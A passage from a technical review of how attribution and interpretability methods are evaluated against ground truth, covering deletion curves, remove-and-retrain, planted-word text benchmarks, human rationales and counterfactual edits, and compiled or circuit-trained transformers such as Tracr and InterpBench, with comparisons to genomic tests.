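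Hase and colleagues found some evidence of this. They used the same search methods on ordinary models and on models trained to accept masked text, and comprehensiveness was usually lower on the mask-trained models. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, for example, their best search method scored 72.8 points on the ordinary models and 47.8 on the mask-trained ones. They think it is easier with ordinary models to find a set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

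A steep deletion curve shows that the model is sensitive to the top-ranked positions under one kind of masking. It doesn't show how the model combines those positions, or whether it would respond the same way to a natural change. If masking random positions gives an equally steep curve, the attribution map is no better than a random ranking on this test. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the margin over random masking instead of the raw drop.

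### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR masks the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the masked images and measures its accuracy. If the map is good, masking should remove the useful information, and accuracy should fall sharply. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method were no better than a random choice of pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine several noisy maps of the same image, did much better than random.

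ROAR requires training many networks. The study covered 18 attribution methods and three image collections, with five networks trained from scratch for each method and each level of removal. The more basic objection is that ROAR tests a new network, although the map was supposed to explain the original one.

A toy example from the same paper makes the difference clear, though Hooker and colleagues draw another lesson from it. They generated data with 16 inputs,

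$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i \eta + \frac{\epsilon_i}{10}$$

where the label depends only on the sign of $z$, and $a_i$ is zero for all but four inputs. They then removed the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until those 12 were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR.

But all 16 inputs share the noise term $\eta$, which is much larger than the signal. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it, so the original model very likely did depend on them. If so, the ordinary deletion curve correctly reflected the model's dependence on its inputs, while ROAR correctly identified which inputs carry information about the label. The two tests could also disagree when two motifs are redundant, because a retrained network could switch to the second motif after the first was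 deleted, even if the original network had never used the second.

Retraining also introduces a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet one type of blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. On ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, the figures were 78 and 76.

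The reason seems to be the shape of the masked area. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network still reached 71 per cent accuracy, but it reached only 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Neighbouring DNA bases don't in this way, so the bias may be weaker there or even reversed.

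### Training the model to accept masks

Another repair is to train the model on masked inputs before testing it. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model already trained to fill in masked words. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the words in the other half, from none to all. They then run the deletion test on the same model that the map explains. They recompute the map after each round of masking, because masking one of two redundant words may make the other important.

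They also ran a version of the fully masked check. When every word is masked, a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, unlike models with masked fine-tuning. A statistical test on the internal activations then checked whether partly masked texts differed from the training data. The test consistently detected no difference only for models with masked fine-tuning.

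Training this way did not reduce accuracy on normal text across 16 datasets, but it took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge for the larger model. When Hase and colleagues used a similar procedure, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

Masking methods still have an advantage, however. Madsen and colleagues measured the area between the random curve and each method's curve. On film reviews, it was 56.4 points for beam search, 51.6 for removing one word at a time and 31.8 for integrated gradients. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave −3.7, slightly worse than random. On an artificial question-answering task, the first three methods were almost level, at 41.1, 40.2 and 40.3, so a method's lead on one task is a poor guide to its lead on another.

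The main limitation is that someone has to train the model this way from the start of fine-tuning. A test on a specially trained copy reveals little about a model already in use. This training is practical for new genomic models, and Madsen and colleagues mention genomes as a suitable application.

### More natural replacements

One can also keep the model unchanged and choose a less disruptive replacement. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and used the model's remaining accuracy to judge how familiar the damaged text still was to it. Using the mask token or blocking the model's attention to the word worked best. Cutting the word out or setting its internal representation to zero often did worse.

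The most natural-looking option was frequently the worst. It filled each gap with words that another language model rated as plausible and averaged the predictions over many fillings. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method's, and it took a great deal of computation. One likely reason for the low accuracy is that a plausible word is also evidence. If a model fills the gap in "the film was ___" with "terrible", it adds a negative opinion to the review. Random DNA also acted as evidence in the TBP model, which scored it higher than real binding sites.

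In genomics, a test can mutate the input, since every single-base change produces a sequence that could exist. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues, 2022) used such changes to score seven attribution methods on a model that predicts where cells start translating RNA into protein. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best. It picked out the Kozak sequence (a short pattern around the true start) and the harmful effect of a premature stop signal.

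Text has no equally small and neutral change, and models that generate text usually lack a mask token. For GPT-2, Edin and colleagues had to use the token that marks the end of a text, which could easily have its own effect on the model in the middle of a sentence. Madsen and colleagues suggest introducing a mask token in an extra round of pre-training, or telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that some words have been redacted. With either approach, the deletion test would depend on how well the model treats masked words as missing. One can check this roughly by giving the model a text with every word redacted.

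## Text tasks in which the deciding words are known

Deletion tests compare an attribution map only with the model. To check a text model's map against anything else, researchers need a task in which they know, independently of the model, which words decide the answer. They can plant such words, ask people to mark them, or edit a text and ask readers whether the right answer has changed. The table pairs these options with the genomic tests they most resemble.

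| Genomic test | Nearest counterpart in text | What the ground truth describes | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted motifs | Planted words that decide the label | The rule behind the artificial data | Very little |
| Annotated binding sites | Words that people mark as evidence | What people regard as evidence | Binding is a measurement, while a marked word is an opinion |
| Saturation mutagenesis | Small edits with new labels from readers | How readers respond to a change | A base has three alternatives and a word has thousands |
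| CRISPRi on a distant enhancer | Removing one example from a long prompt | The rule that the example settles | The model may follow the rule without the example |

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, sort such checks by whether they use annotations, controlled data or models with a visible formula. They warn that the first two provide only a subjective or approximate ground truth. No ground truth in the table directly describes what the model computes.

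### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, adapted the planted-motif design to text. They used sentences from film reviews (about 20 tokens each), full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of these texts, inserted invented words at random positions and set each copy's label by a rule. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. There were three kinds of rule:

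- One word: the invented word A means one label and B means the other.
- Word in context: A and B decide the label only if a third invented word, C, is also present.
- Ordered pair: A and B both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

For rules that involve two words, they also put single invented words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one of these words alone would not predict the label.

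They then checked that the networks used the planted words. On a test set in which every text followed the rule, networks trained with the planted words were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while networks trained only on the original texts were 50 per cent accurate, which is chance. The accurate networks must therefore have used the planted words, because nothing else in those texts predicts the label.

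The check is weaker for the word-in-context rule. Every text in that test set contains C, so a network that relied only on A or B would also get every text right. The ordinary texts with single invented words favored learning the full rule, but only deleting C and rerunning the network would show whether it had learned it.

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of planted words among the top-ranked positions, using the top position for the one-word rule and the top two for the others. On the short review sentences, a random ranking would score about 0.05 for one word and just under 0.1 for two. The table gives results on those sentences for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, and for BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The placeholder reference is a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM.

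| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder reference | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
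| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The ranking of methods depends on the network. Someone who tested the methods on the LSTM might choose gradient-times-input, but on BERT that method ranked the planted word first in only 29 per cent of texts. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of the planted words in the LSTM's two-word tasks. The LSTM probably used both words, because other methods found them more often in the same network.

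Rankings also changed with the task. Gradient-times-input found the single planted word in every LSTM test, but its precision for a word in context fell from 0.76 on short sentences to 0.35 on full reviews. With the LSTM, gradient length found the single planted word almost every time in film reviews but only 37 per cent of the time in Wikipedia comments.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A network represents each word by hundreds of numbers, so each word has hundreds of gradients that must be combined into one score. For BERT, taking the L2 norm of these gradients gave a precision of 0.87 or more on every task, whereas averaging them gave 0.34 to 0.46.

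On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero reference scored exactly the same as gradient-times-input on all nine combinations of dataset and rule. This is probably because BERT rescales each word's numbers to a standard size before using them. If so, shrinking a word towards zero changes almost nothing in the rest of the network, and the points between zero and the word add no information beyond the word itself. A zero reference is therefore no more neutral for BERT than a grid of zeros is for a DNA model.

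Each result comes from a single training run, and the planted rules are much simpler than the ways people express opinions. Even so, the poor scores on the one-word rule are hard to excuse, because the network clearly used the word and another method found it.

### Words that people mark as evidence

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets in which people marked the parts of a text that support its label, called rationales. The texts include film reviews, reports of medical trials, encyclopedia passages with claims to check, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. Annotators agreed well on what to mark, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets that have agreement figures (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

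DeYoung and colleagues scored three kinds of map by how well they agreed with the rationales (auPRC) and by how far the prediction fell after they deleted the top-ranked words (comprehensiveness). The table gives results for three datasets.

| Dataset and measure | Attention weights | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trials: agreement with people | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
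| Medical trials: fall after deletion | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Film reviews: agreement with people | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Film reviews: fall after deletion | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Common-sense questions: agreement with people | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| Common-sense questions: fall after deletion | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |

On film reviews, the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. The disagreement is more extreme on the medical trials, where attention found the evidence that people had marked far better than chance, but deleting the words it ranked highest had no effect. However, that network was poor at its task, so there was little correct reasoning to disrupt. On the common-sense questions, a random map agrees with people at 0.594, and both the gradient and LIME score lower. An agreement of 0.6 is therefore barely above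 chance on those questions, whereas 0.5 is far above chance on the medical trials.

The two measures do not always conflict. LIME was best on both for the fact-checking claims and the sentence pairs. Its lead on deletion is partly due to its design, because LIME itself works by masking words.

A faithful map can disagree with a rationale because the network uses different evidence from the people who marked the words. In the sentence-pair task, the network must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) reports that a network trained on the second sentence alone was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. If a network relied only on clues in the second sentence,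 a faithful map would highlight nothing in the first. But the annotation rules required people to mark at least one word in the first sentence whenever the second followed from it or contradicted it, so this map would lose points even if it were perfectly faithful.

Rationales can also be incomplete. A person may stop marking a film review after finding enough evidence, while the network may use remarks further down. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for parts of several datasets. Catalogues of binding sites can likewise omit sites that a network uses.

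Researchers still count agreement with human judgement in a method's favour. Pramanik (2026) does so in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, which presents a new attribution method for models that generate text. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that integrated gradients pick out a narrow set of abusive keywords in hateful posts and miss other words that people marked. The paper treats this as a weakness of the method, but masking those keywords also sharply reduced the models' accuracy. The models may rely on the keywords and overlook the context, in which case integrated gradients correctly exposed a weakness in the models.

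*DMDIntel* does not show which explanation is correct. To test this, one could add or remove the context words while keeping the keywords and see whether the prediction changes.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap when LLaMA and Qwen models edited texts to change their own answers. Edits guided by a rationale tended to be smaller and closer to what people had marked. But in 12 of 20 settings, the edits were most faithful when the model's original prediction stayed in the conversation. On film reviews, overlap with human rationales under the basic prompt rose from 0.285 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.543 for the largest. Larger models may therefore give more convincing explanations without giving equally faithful ones.

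### Editing a text until its label changes

Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 film reviews. The revised text had to make sense and contain no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced an adjective, some added quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and some changed only the rating, such as from 3 stars to 8.

The edited texts from Kaushik and colleagues are the closest text has to saturation mutagenesis. An editor changes the input, and people decide what the new text means without consulting the model, much as a cell's response to a mutation doesn't depend on a sequence model's prediction. However, a mutagenesis experiment tests nearly every base, including those that turn out not to matter. The editors were trying to change the label, so their edits show one set of changes that works but not which other changes would have worked or failed.

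Editors also differed greatly in which words they changed. Two people revised each review, and the researchers measured overlap as the number of positions both had changed divided by the number either had changed. The overlap was 41.6 per cent for reviews of up to 50 tokens but 16.2 per cent for the longest. If one editor's changes served as the answer key, another editor's equally good changes would score badly.

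Human edits to reviews are more useful for testing the model. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was 80 per cent accurate on original reviews but 51 per cent accurate on edited ones, no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87.4 to 82.2 per cent. The linear classifier had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The editors had no reason to change these words, so a faithful attribution map of that classifier would highlight words they had left unchanged.

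Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test examples from ten datasets. The experts did not consult a model while editing, to avoid targeting one model's particular mistakes. On film reviews, people were 94.3 per cent accurate on the originals and 93.9 per cent on the edited versions. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8 to 84.2 per cent, and it got both versions right in only 77.8 per cent of cases. Since people found the edited reviews no harder, the drop reflects a weakness in the model.

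Gardner and colleagues point out that such edits can show that a model is wrong but not that it is right, because nobody can label every text close to the original. Researchers can come much closer to labeling every nearby DNA sequence, because an assay can measure the effect of almost every single-base change.

### One review and three edits

Judging a map with edits requires comparing the map with the change in the model's output, and that change with the change in readers' labels. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provides measurements of both changes. Crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what was written about food, service, ambiance or noise. Five other people then rated each version overall from one to five stars. The researchers also ran the texts through a BERT classifier trained to predict the rating.

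This example uses an invented review, "Lovely food, rude waiter, loud room." It assumes that readers and BERT both give the review three stars, and that each edit below has the average effect that Abraham and colleagues measured for that kind of change.

| Edit | Readers' rating | BERT's rating | Change for readers | Change for BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely → awful | 1.16 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −1.90 |
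| rude → friendly | 3.98 | 4.42 | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| loud → quiet | 3.72 | 3.75 | +0.72 | +0.75 |

A map that gives "rude" a score of −1.42 is faithful to BERT's response to this edit. A map that gives it −0.98 matches the readers better but does not show the model's error of 0.44 stars, which comes from putting too much weight on the waiter. If researchers scored maps only against readers, they would choose the less faithful map.

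Abraham and colleagues used the edits to test six methods that estimate how much a whole topic, such as food quality, affects the model's output, rather than scoring individual words. A simple baseline did best overall. It finds another real review with the same combination of opinions as the edited version and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the matching review. Only one method matched the baseline at predicting the direction in which the output changed. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline used information about the edit and the review's other topics that several methods did not have.

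*LIBERTy* (2026) replaces the human editors with a language model that generates texts from an explicit causal model, which specifies how each property of a case affects the others. This provides reference effects for five models without costly annotation. But the ground truth now describes the causal model and the text generator, and no longer includes readers' independent responses.

### Where text stops behaving like DNA

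#### No neutral substitution

"Lovely" could become "awful", "edible", "fine" or thousands of other words, each with a different effect. Some replacements also force other changes. In Abraham and colleagues' example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", making the waiter friendly also means changing "but" to "and".

Abraham and colleagues' data also give no reason to treat an omitted remark as neutral in every review. Removing a complaint about the food raised the readers' rating by an average of 1.37 stars, and removing praise lowered it by 1.02. If an omitted remark were a fixed midpoint, turning a complaint into praise should add 2.39 stars, but the measured average was 1.84. The three averages come from different sets of reviews, which may explain some of the gap.

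#### Meaning spread over many words

Long reviews often repeat the same opinion, so editors have to change many words at once, and their edits no longer show how much each word matters. This may be one reason Kaushik and colleagues' editors agreed less on longer reviews.

The same difficulty arises with current models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the tokens they ranked highest. Several methods did well when a short phrase contained the answer to a question, but all of them except the paper's own method did much worse on film reviews. Good results on such questions therefore do not show that a method will work on reviews.

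#### No agreed answer

For 12 per cent of Abraham and colleagues' reviews, no three of the five readers chose the same rating. Adding readers gives a better estimate of the average opinion, but there may be no single correct rating, whereas repeating a noisy reporter assay improves the estimate of one physical quantity. Advice, summaries and open conversation are harder still, because people often disagree about what counts as a correct response and so about which edits should change it.

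### Prompts in which a rule fixes the answer

Some tasks, including some in grammar, avoid disagreement because a rule determines the answer. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last words show that "with" belongs to "talks". Gardner and colleagues changed the ending to "with great urgency", so that "with" belongs to "demanded". A parser, a program that works out sentence structure, got both versions right in only 17.3 per cent of such pairs. An edit like this took an expert about 15 minutes.

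In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts whose examples follow a rule. One task involves counting letters. A prompt may show "aa" becoming "aaaa" and "hh" becoming "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling the number. If another example shows "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", the rule must be to add two, so "i" should become "iii". All but one of the examples in a prompt are ambiguous in this way, and the remaining one settles the rule. Three other tasks use sentences, with rules based on features such as the form of the verb or the presence of an adjective.

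The researchers fine-tuned six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families on the tasks and kept only prompts that a model answered correctly. They added up the attribution scores within each example and checked whether the deciding example ranked first or in the top two. With ten examples, a random ranking would put it first 10 per cent of the time and in the top two 20 per cent of the time. The tasks are small and artificial, and all six models date from 2023 or 2024, but the prompts allow an exact test of whether an attribution map highlights the information that determines the rule.

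Removing one example at a time found the deciding example most often, as expected from the design. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient usually did best and integrated gradients did worst. Ye and colleagues suggest the reason is that the intermediate points between an all-zeros prompt and the real one may not represent the same task. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model to name the most informative example worked better. With more examples in the prompt, gradient methods still did well and the models' own answers became less reliable.

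If the models needed the deciding example, removal should have ranked it first almost every time, but it often did not. Without that example, Gemma-2-2B usually followed a default rule. In a letter-choice task, it was then right 98 per cent of the time when the default rule was correct and 0.5 per cent of the time when the other rule was correct. Each rule was correct in half of the prompts. Where the default was correct, removing the deciding example changed little, so the ranking was close to chance. With ten examples, chance ranking in that half and success in the other would put the deciding example first in about 55 per cent of cases, and the actual figure was 56.0 per cent.

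Default rules do not explain every failure. In both the letter-counting task and a task based on adjectives and capital letters, the model chose its default rule about two thirds of the time. Yet removal ranked the deciding example first in 92.2 per cent of the counting prompts and only 51.1 per cent of the prompts in the other task. The model may also have combined information from several examples in a way that removing one at a time does not reveal.

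A map that misses the deciding example may therefore still be faithful. The example settles the question for someone who knows only the prompt, but the model may already prefer the right rule because of its training. Measuring the effect of training requires looking beyond the prompt. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented facts that were absent from their earlier training, so the models could have learned each fact only from the documents that introduced it. Those documents provide a ground truth for methods that trace an answer to training documents, but not for maps of the words in a prompt.

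Computer code comes closer to DNA because running a program shows whether an edit changes its result. Code also allows neutral substitutions, since renaming a function's parameters consistently does not change what it calculates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a case in which a language model misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" changed how often the model made this mistake by at least 50 percentage points. The code behaved the same under both sets of names, so the difference came from the model's response to the names.

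The paper makes many such edits to prompts and measures how often the model's behaviour changes. These measured changes are ground truth about the model, even when nobody agrees on the right response. The paper does not treat the investigators' written explanations as ground truth, because a convincing explanation may be incomplete or wrong. An attribution map for the function mistake should give weight to the parameter names, even though a programmer marking the evidence for the correct range would have good reason to ignore them.

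## Networks built or trained to contain a known mechanism

When researchers plant words in a text or motifs in synthetic DNA, they know the right answer but not how a network arrives at it. Some therefore build the network as well, or train it under constraints that prescribe its internal steps, so that they have a ground truth about the model itself. However, these networks are small and artificial.

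### Weights set by hand

Planting evidence in the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to use it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show this in *AttributionLab* with a network trained on just two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when given only the shapes near the edge, but it failed when given only the central shapes, which it had not learned to use.

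For their main tests they set every weight themselves. The network decides which of four colours covers the most pixels in an image. Its basic part recognises a whole number $N$:

$$I_{>N}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-N) - \text{ReLU}(x-N-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>N}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ exceeds $N$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only if $x = N$. Three such parts, one each for red, green and blue, recognise a colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and a softmax function turns the four counts into probabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the correct map gives each pixel of the winning colour a score of 1, each pixel of the other three colours −1, and the background 0.

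Even here the correct scores are disputable. Suppose the colours cover 100, 98, 60 and 60 pixels. The winner's probability is then $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. Removing one of its pixels lowers this to 0.73, and removing one of the runner-up's pixels raises it to 0.95. Removing a pixel of either remaining colour has no measurable effect. A map that matched these effects exactly would lose points for the last two colours, so determining the correct scores requires specifying what change they should measure, even when every weight is known.

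Zhang and colleagues also made the network respond erratically to any colour outside the five in its images, to imitate how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. Integrated gradients gave the background random scores when the reference was black. Its precision improved markedly when the reference was the true background, a dark grey that looks almost the same as black. Because the researchers built this sensitivity into the network, the size of the effect is weak evidence about trained networks.

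DeepSHAP located the coloured pixels well but often gave them the wrong sign. GradCAM found the winning colour but missed the pixels that counted against it. It also lost precision because it computes a coarse map and stretches it to the size of the image.

#### Checking the deletion test itself

A known mechanism can also be used to check evaluation scores that don't require one. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by agreement with the correct map, then by three such scores. These were the insertion curve, the deletion curve and Sensitivity-N, which masks random sets of pixels and correlates the change in the prediction with the total attribution of the masked pixels. The table compares the paper's reported rank correlations with those calculated from the rankings in its appendix.

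| Score | Erratic response to new colours: reported | From printed rankings | No erratic response: reported | From printed rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The two sets of values don't match, though both are higher without the erratic response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make such scores unreliable, which is plausible, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The deletion test ranked the eight methods identically in both cases, so its correlation with the ground-truth ranking rose only because that ranking changed, from one based on the winning colour alone to one based on all four colours. The experiment does show that a deletion test can rank methods quite differently from a comparison with the intended answer.

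### A program compiled into a transformer

Setting weights by hand is laborious, but a compiler such as *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) can do it automatically. Tracr turns short programs into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions and MLP layers process each position separately. Tracr translates each step of the program into one of these two types of layer and reserves separate dimensions of the network's internal state for each variable.

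One of their programs calculates, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. It first marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to and including the current position. The compiled network has four layers. The first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP layer computes the marks, the second attention layer averages them, and the last MLP layer does nothing. For the input "xacx", the correct values are:

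| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output at this position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Attention from the last position | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Contribution to the last output | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The bottom row is the correct attribution map for the last output if the reference contains no x. ISM, Shapley values and integrated gradients should all return it, because the output is a plain sum over positions. Attention weights would be equal for all four letters, which correctly shows where the network reads from but not that only the x's raise the output. The zero for "a" holds only when the letter is replaced, because deleting it would raise the last output from 1/2 to 2/3.

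The correct explanation of the network's internals is just as definite. The marks pass from the first MLP layer to the second attention layer and then to the output. Researchers call such a set of parts and connections a circuit. A method that included either idle layer in this circuit would be wrong.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by squeezing the internal state into fewer dimensions. The program above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. The compressed network apparently stored each item's target position as a single number, while the compiled version used a separate dimension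 for each possible position. The compiler's description was therefore no longer exactly true of the compressed network.

### Training a network to follow a given circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the circuit and trains new weights for it. Of its 86 small transformers, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified circuit for the language task of working out who receives something in a sentence that names two people.

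The training assigns each part of the compiled network to a part of the new one and then compares the two under interventions. An intervention runs a network on one input but replaces the activation of one part with its value from another input, as in activation patching. Take the program that counts x's, with "xacx" as the first input and "aaca" as the second. Replacing the marks in the compiled network changes the last output from 1/2 to 0. Training adjusts the new network until it does three things:

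- It gives the right output when nobody intervenes.
- Replacing the activation of the MLP layer assigned to the marks also changes its last output to 0.
- Replacing the activation of any part outside the circuit leaves the output at 1/2.

An earlier training method lacked the third requirement. Gupta and colleagues found that in networks trained that way, parts outside the circuit often affected the output, even though the parts inside it behaved correctly. The 16 main networks, trained with the third requirement, passed both kinds of intervention test on all of the validation data.

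Gupta and colleagues then checked the match in other ways. Replacing an activation with its average over many inputs had an effect only inside the circuit, as it should, but setting activations to zero also had effects outside it. They concede that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it pushes a network into states it never otherwise reaches. The training also allows parts outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, which zeroing would remove. The circuits are therefore a reliable ground truth for the interventions used in training, but less reliable for others.

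#### How methods for finding circuits scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 networks and used the AUROC to measure how well each separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network's parts. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than one from the basic version of probing about 74 per cent of the time. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each intervention from a gradient, did poorly. EAP-ig, a version that uses integrated gradients, did not differ significantly from ACDC. Sixteen networks are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two, though Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-ig is as good as ACDC.

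The poor result for plain EAP may be partly an artefact of the networks' very small gradients, which possibly arose because training continued until the networks passed every intervention. Similarly, gradient-times-input missed the two redundant motifs because the slope was flat.

Newer tests build on *InterpBench*. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for methods that study a network's internals, includes a model trained in the same way on the two-person language task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted the errors of three methods on the 16 networks. CircuitLasso, which favours circuits with few connections, wrongly added an average of 0.44 connections per network, compared with 0.54 for EAP-ig and 0.85 for EAP. CircuitLasso missed 1.90 connections and EAP-ig missed 1.65, so EAP-ig made slightly fewer errors in total (2.19 against 2.34). Missed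 connections made up 72 to 81 per cent of each method's errors, so the circuits these methods find are more likely to be incomplete than to contain parts that don't belong.

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a candidate by disabling everything else and checking whether the network still performs its task. This resembles the sufficiency score for text. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tested this practice on the *InterpBench* networks. It ran each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The usual score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one that the method had already found. Changing how the other parts were disabled could also change which circuit scored higher.

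Making more such networks is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 but kept 8, because one program took too long to compile and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The 8 programs that worked may well be the easier ones, which would bias a benchmark towards simple circuits.

Researchers can also use known circuits to test explanations written in words. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) annotated the roles of 163 parts in 84 *InterpBench* circuits, so that researchers can grade an AI agent's description of what each part does. Because the circuits implement a variety of programs, an agent is less likely to be remembering a famous circuit from the literature.

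### Controlled data and a check of what the network learned

A less certain but much easier method is to train a network in the ordinary way on controlled data and then test what it relies on. The network's internal steps remain unknown, but an attribution map can still be checked because it describes only the inputs.

#### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted 10 kinds of object into 10 kinds of scene to make 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, about chance, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. A pasted object must therefore matter more to the object network than to the scene network. This establishes only relative importance, but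 it requires no exact scores.

Yang and Kim made three comparisons:

- *Between the two networks.* The object should receive more attribution in the object network. TCAV, which scores a whole concept instead of single pixels, showed the largest difference, closely followed by GradCAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive values, hardly changed when the importance of a pasted dog did.
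- *With and without the object.* In the scene network, the object should receive less attribution than the piece of scenery it covers. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best. A random choice of region would pass about half the time.
- *With an object that changes nothing.* The researchers adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods, though not GradCAM or the plain gradient, gave the area much more attribution than before in over 80 per cent of images.

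The last comparison is the least convincing. The network may use the dog even if its output doesn't change, because some of the dog's pixels may raise the output while others lower it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, so a map that correctly showed both effects would look as if it had highlighted the dog by mistake.

#### Rules that involve several objects

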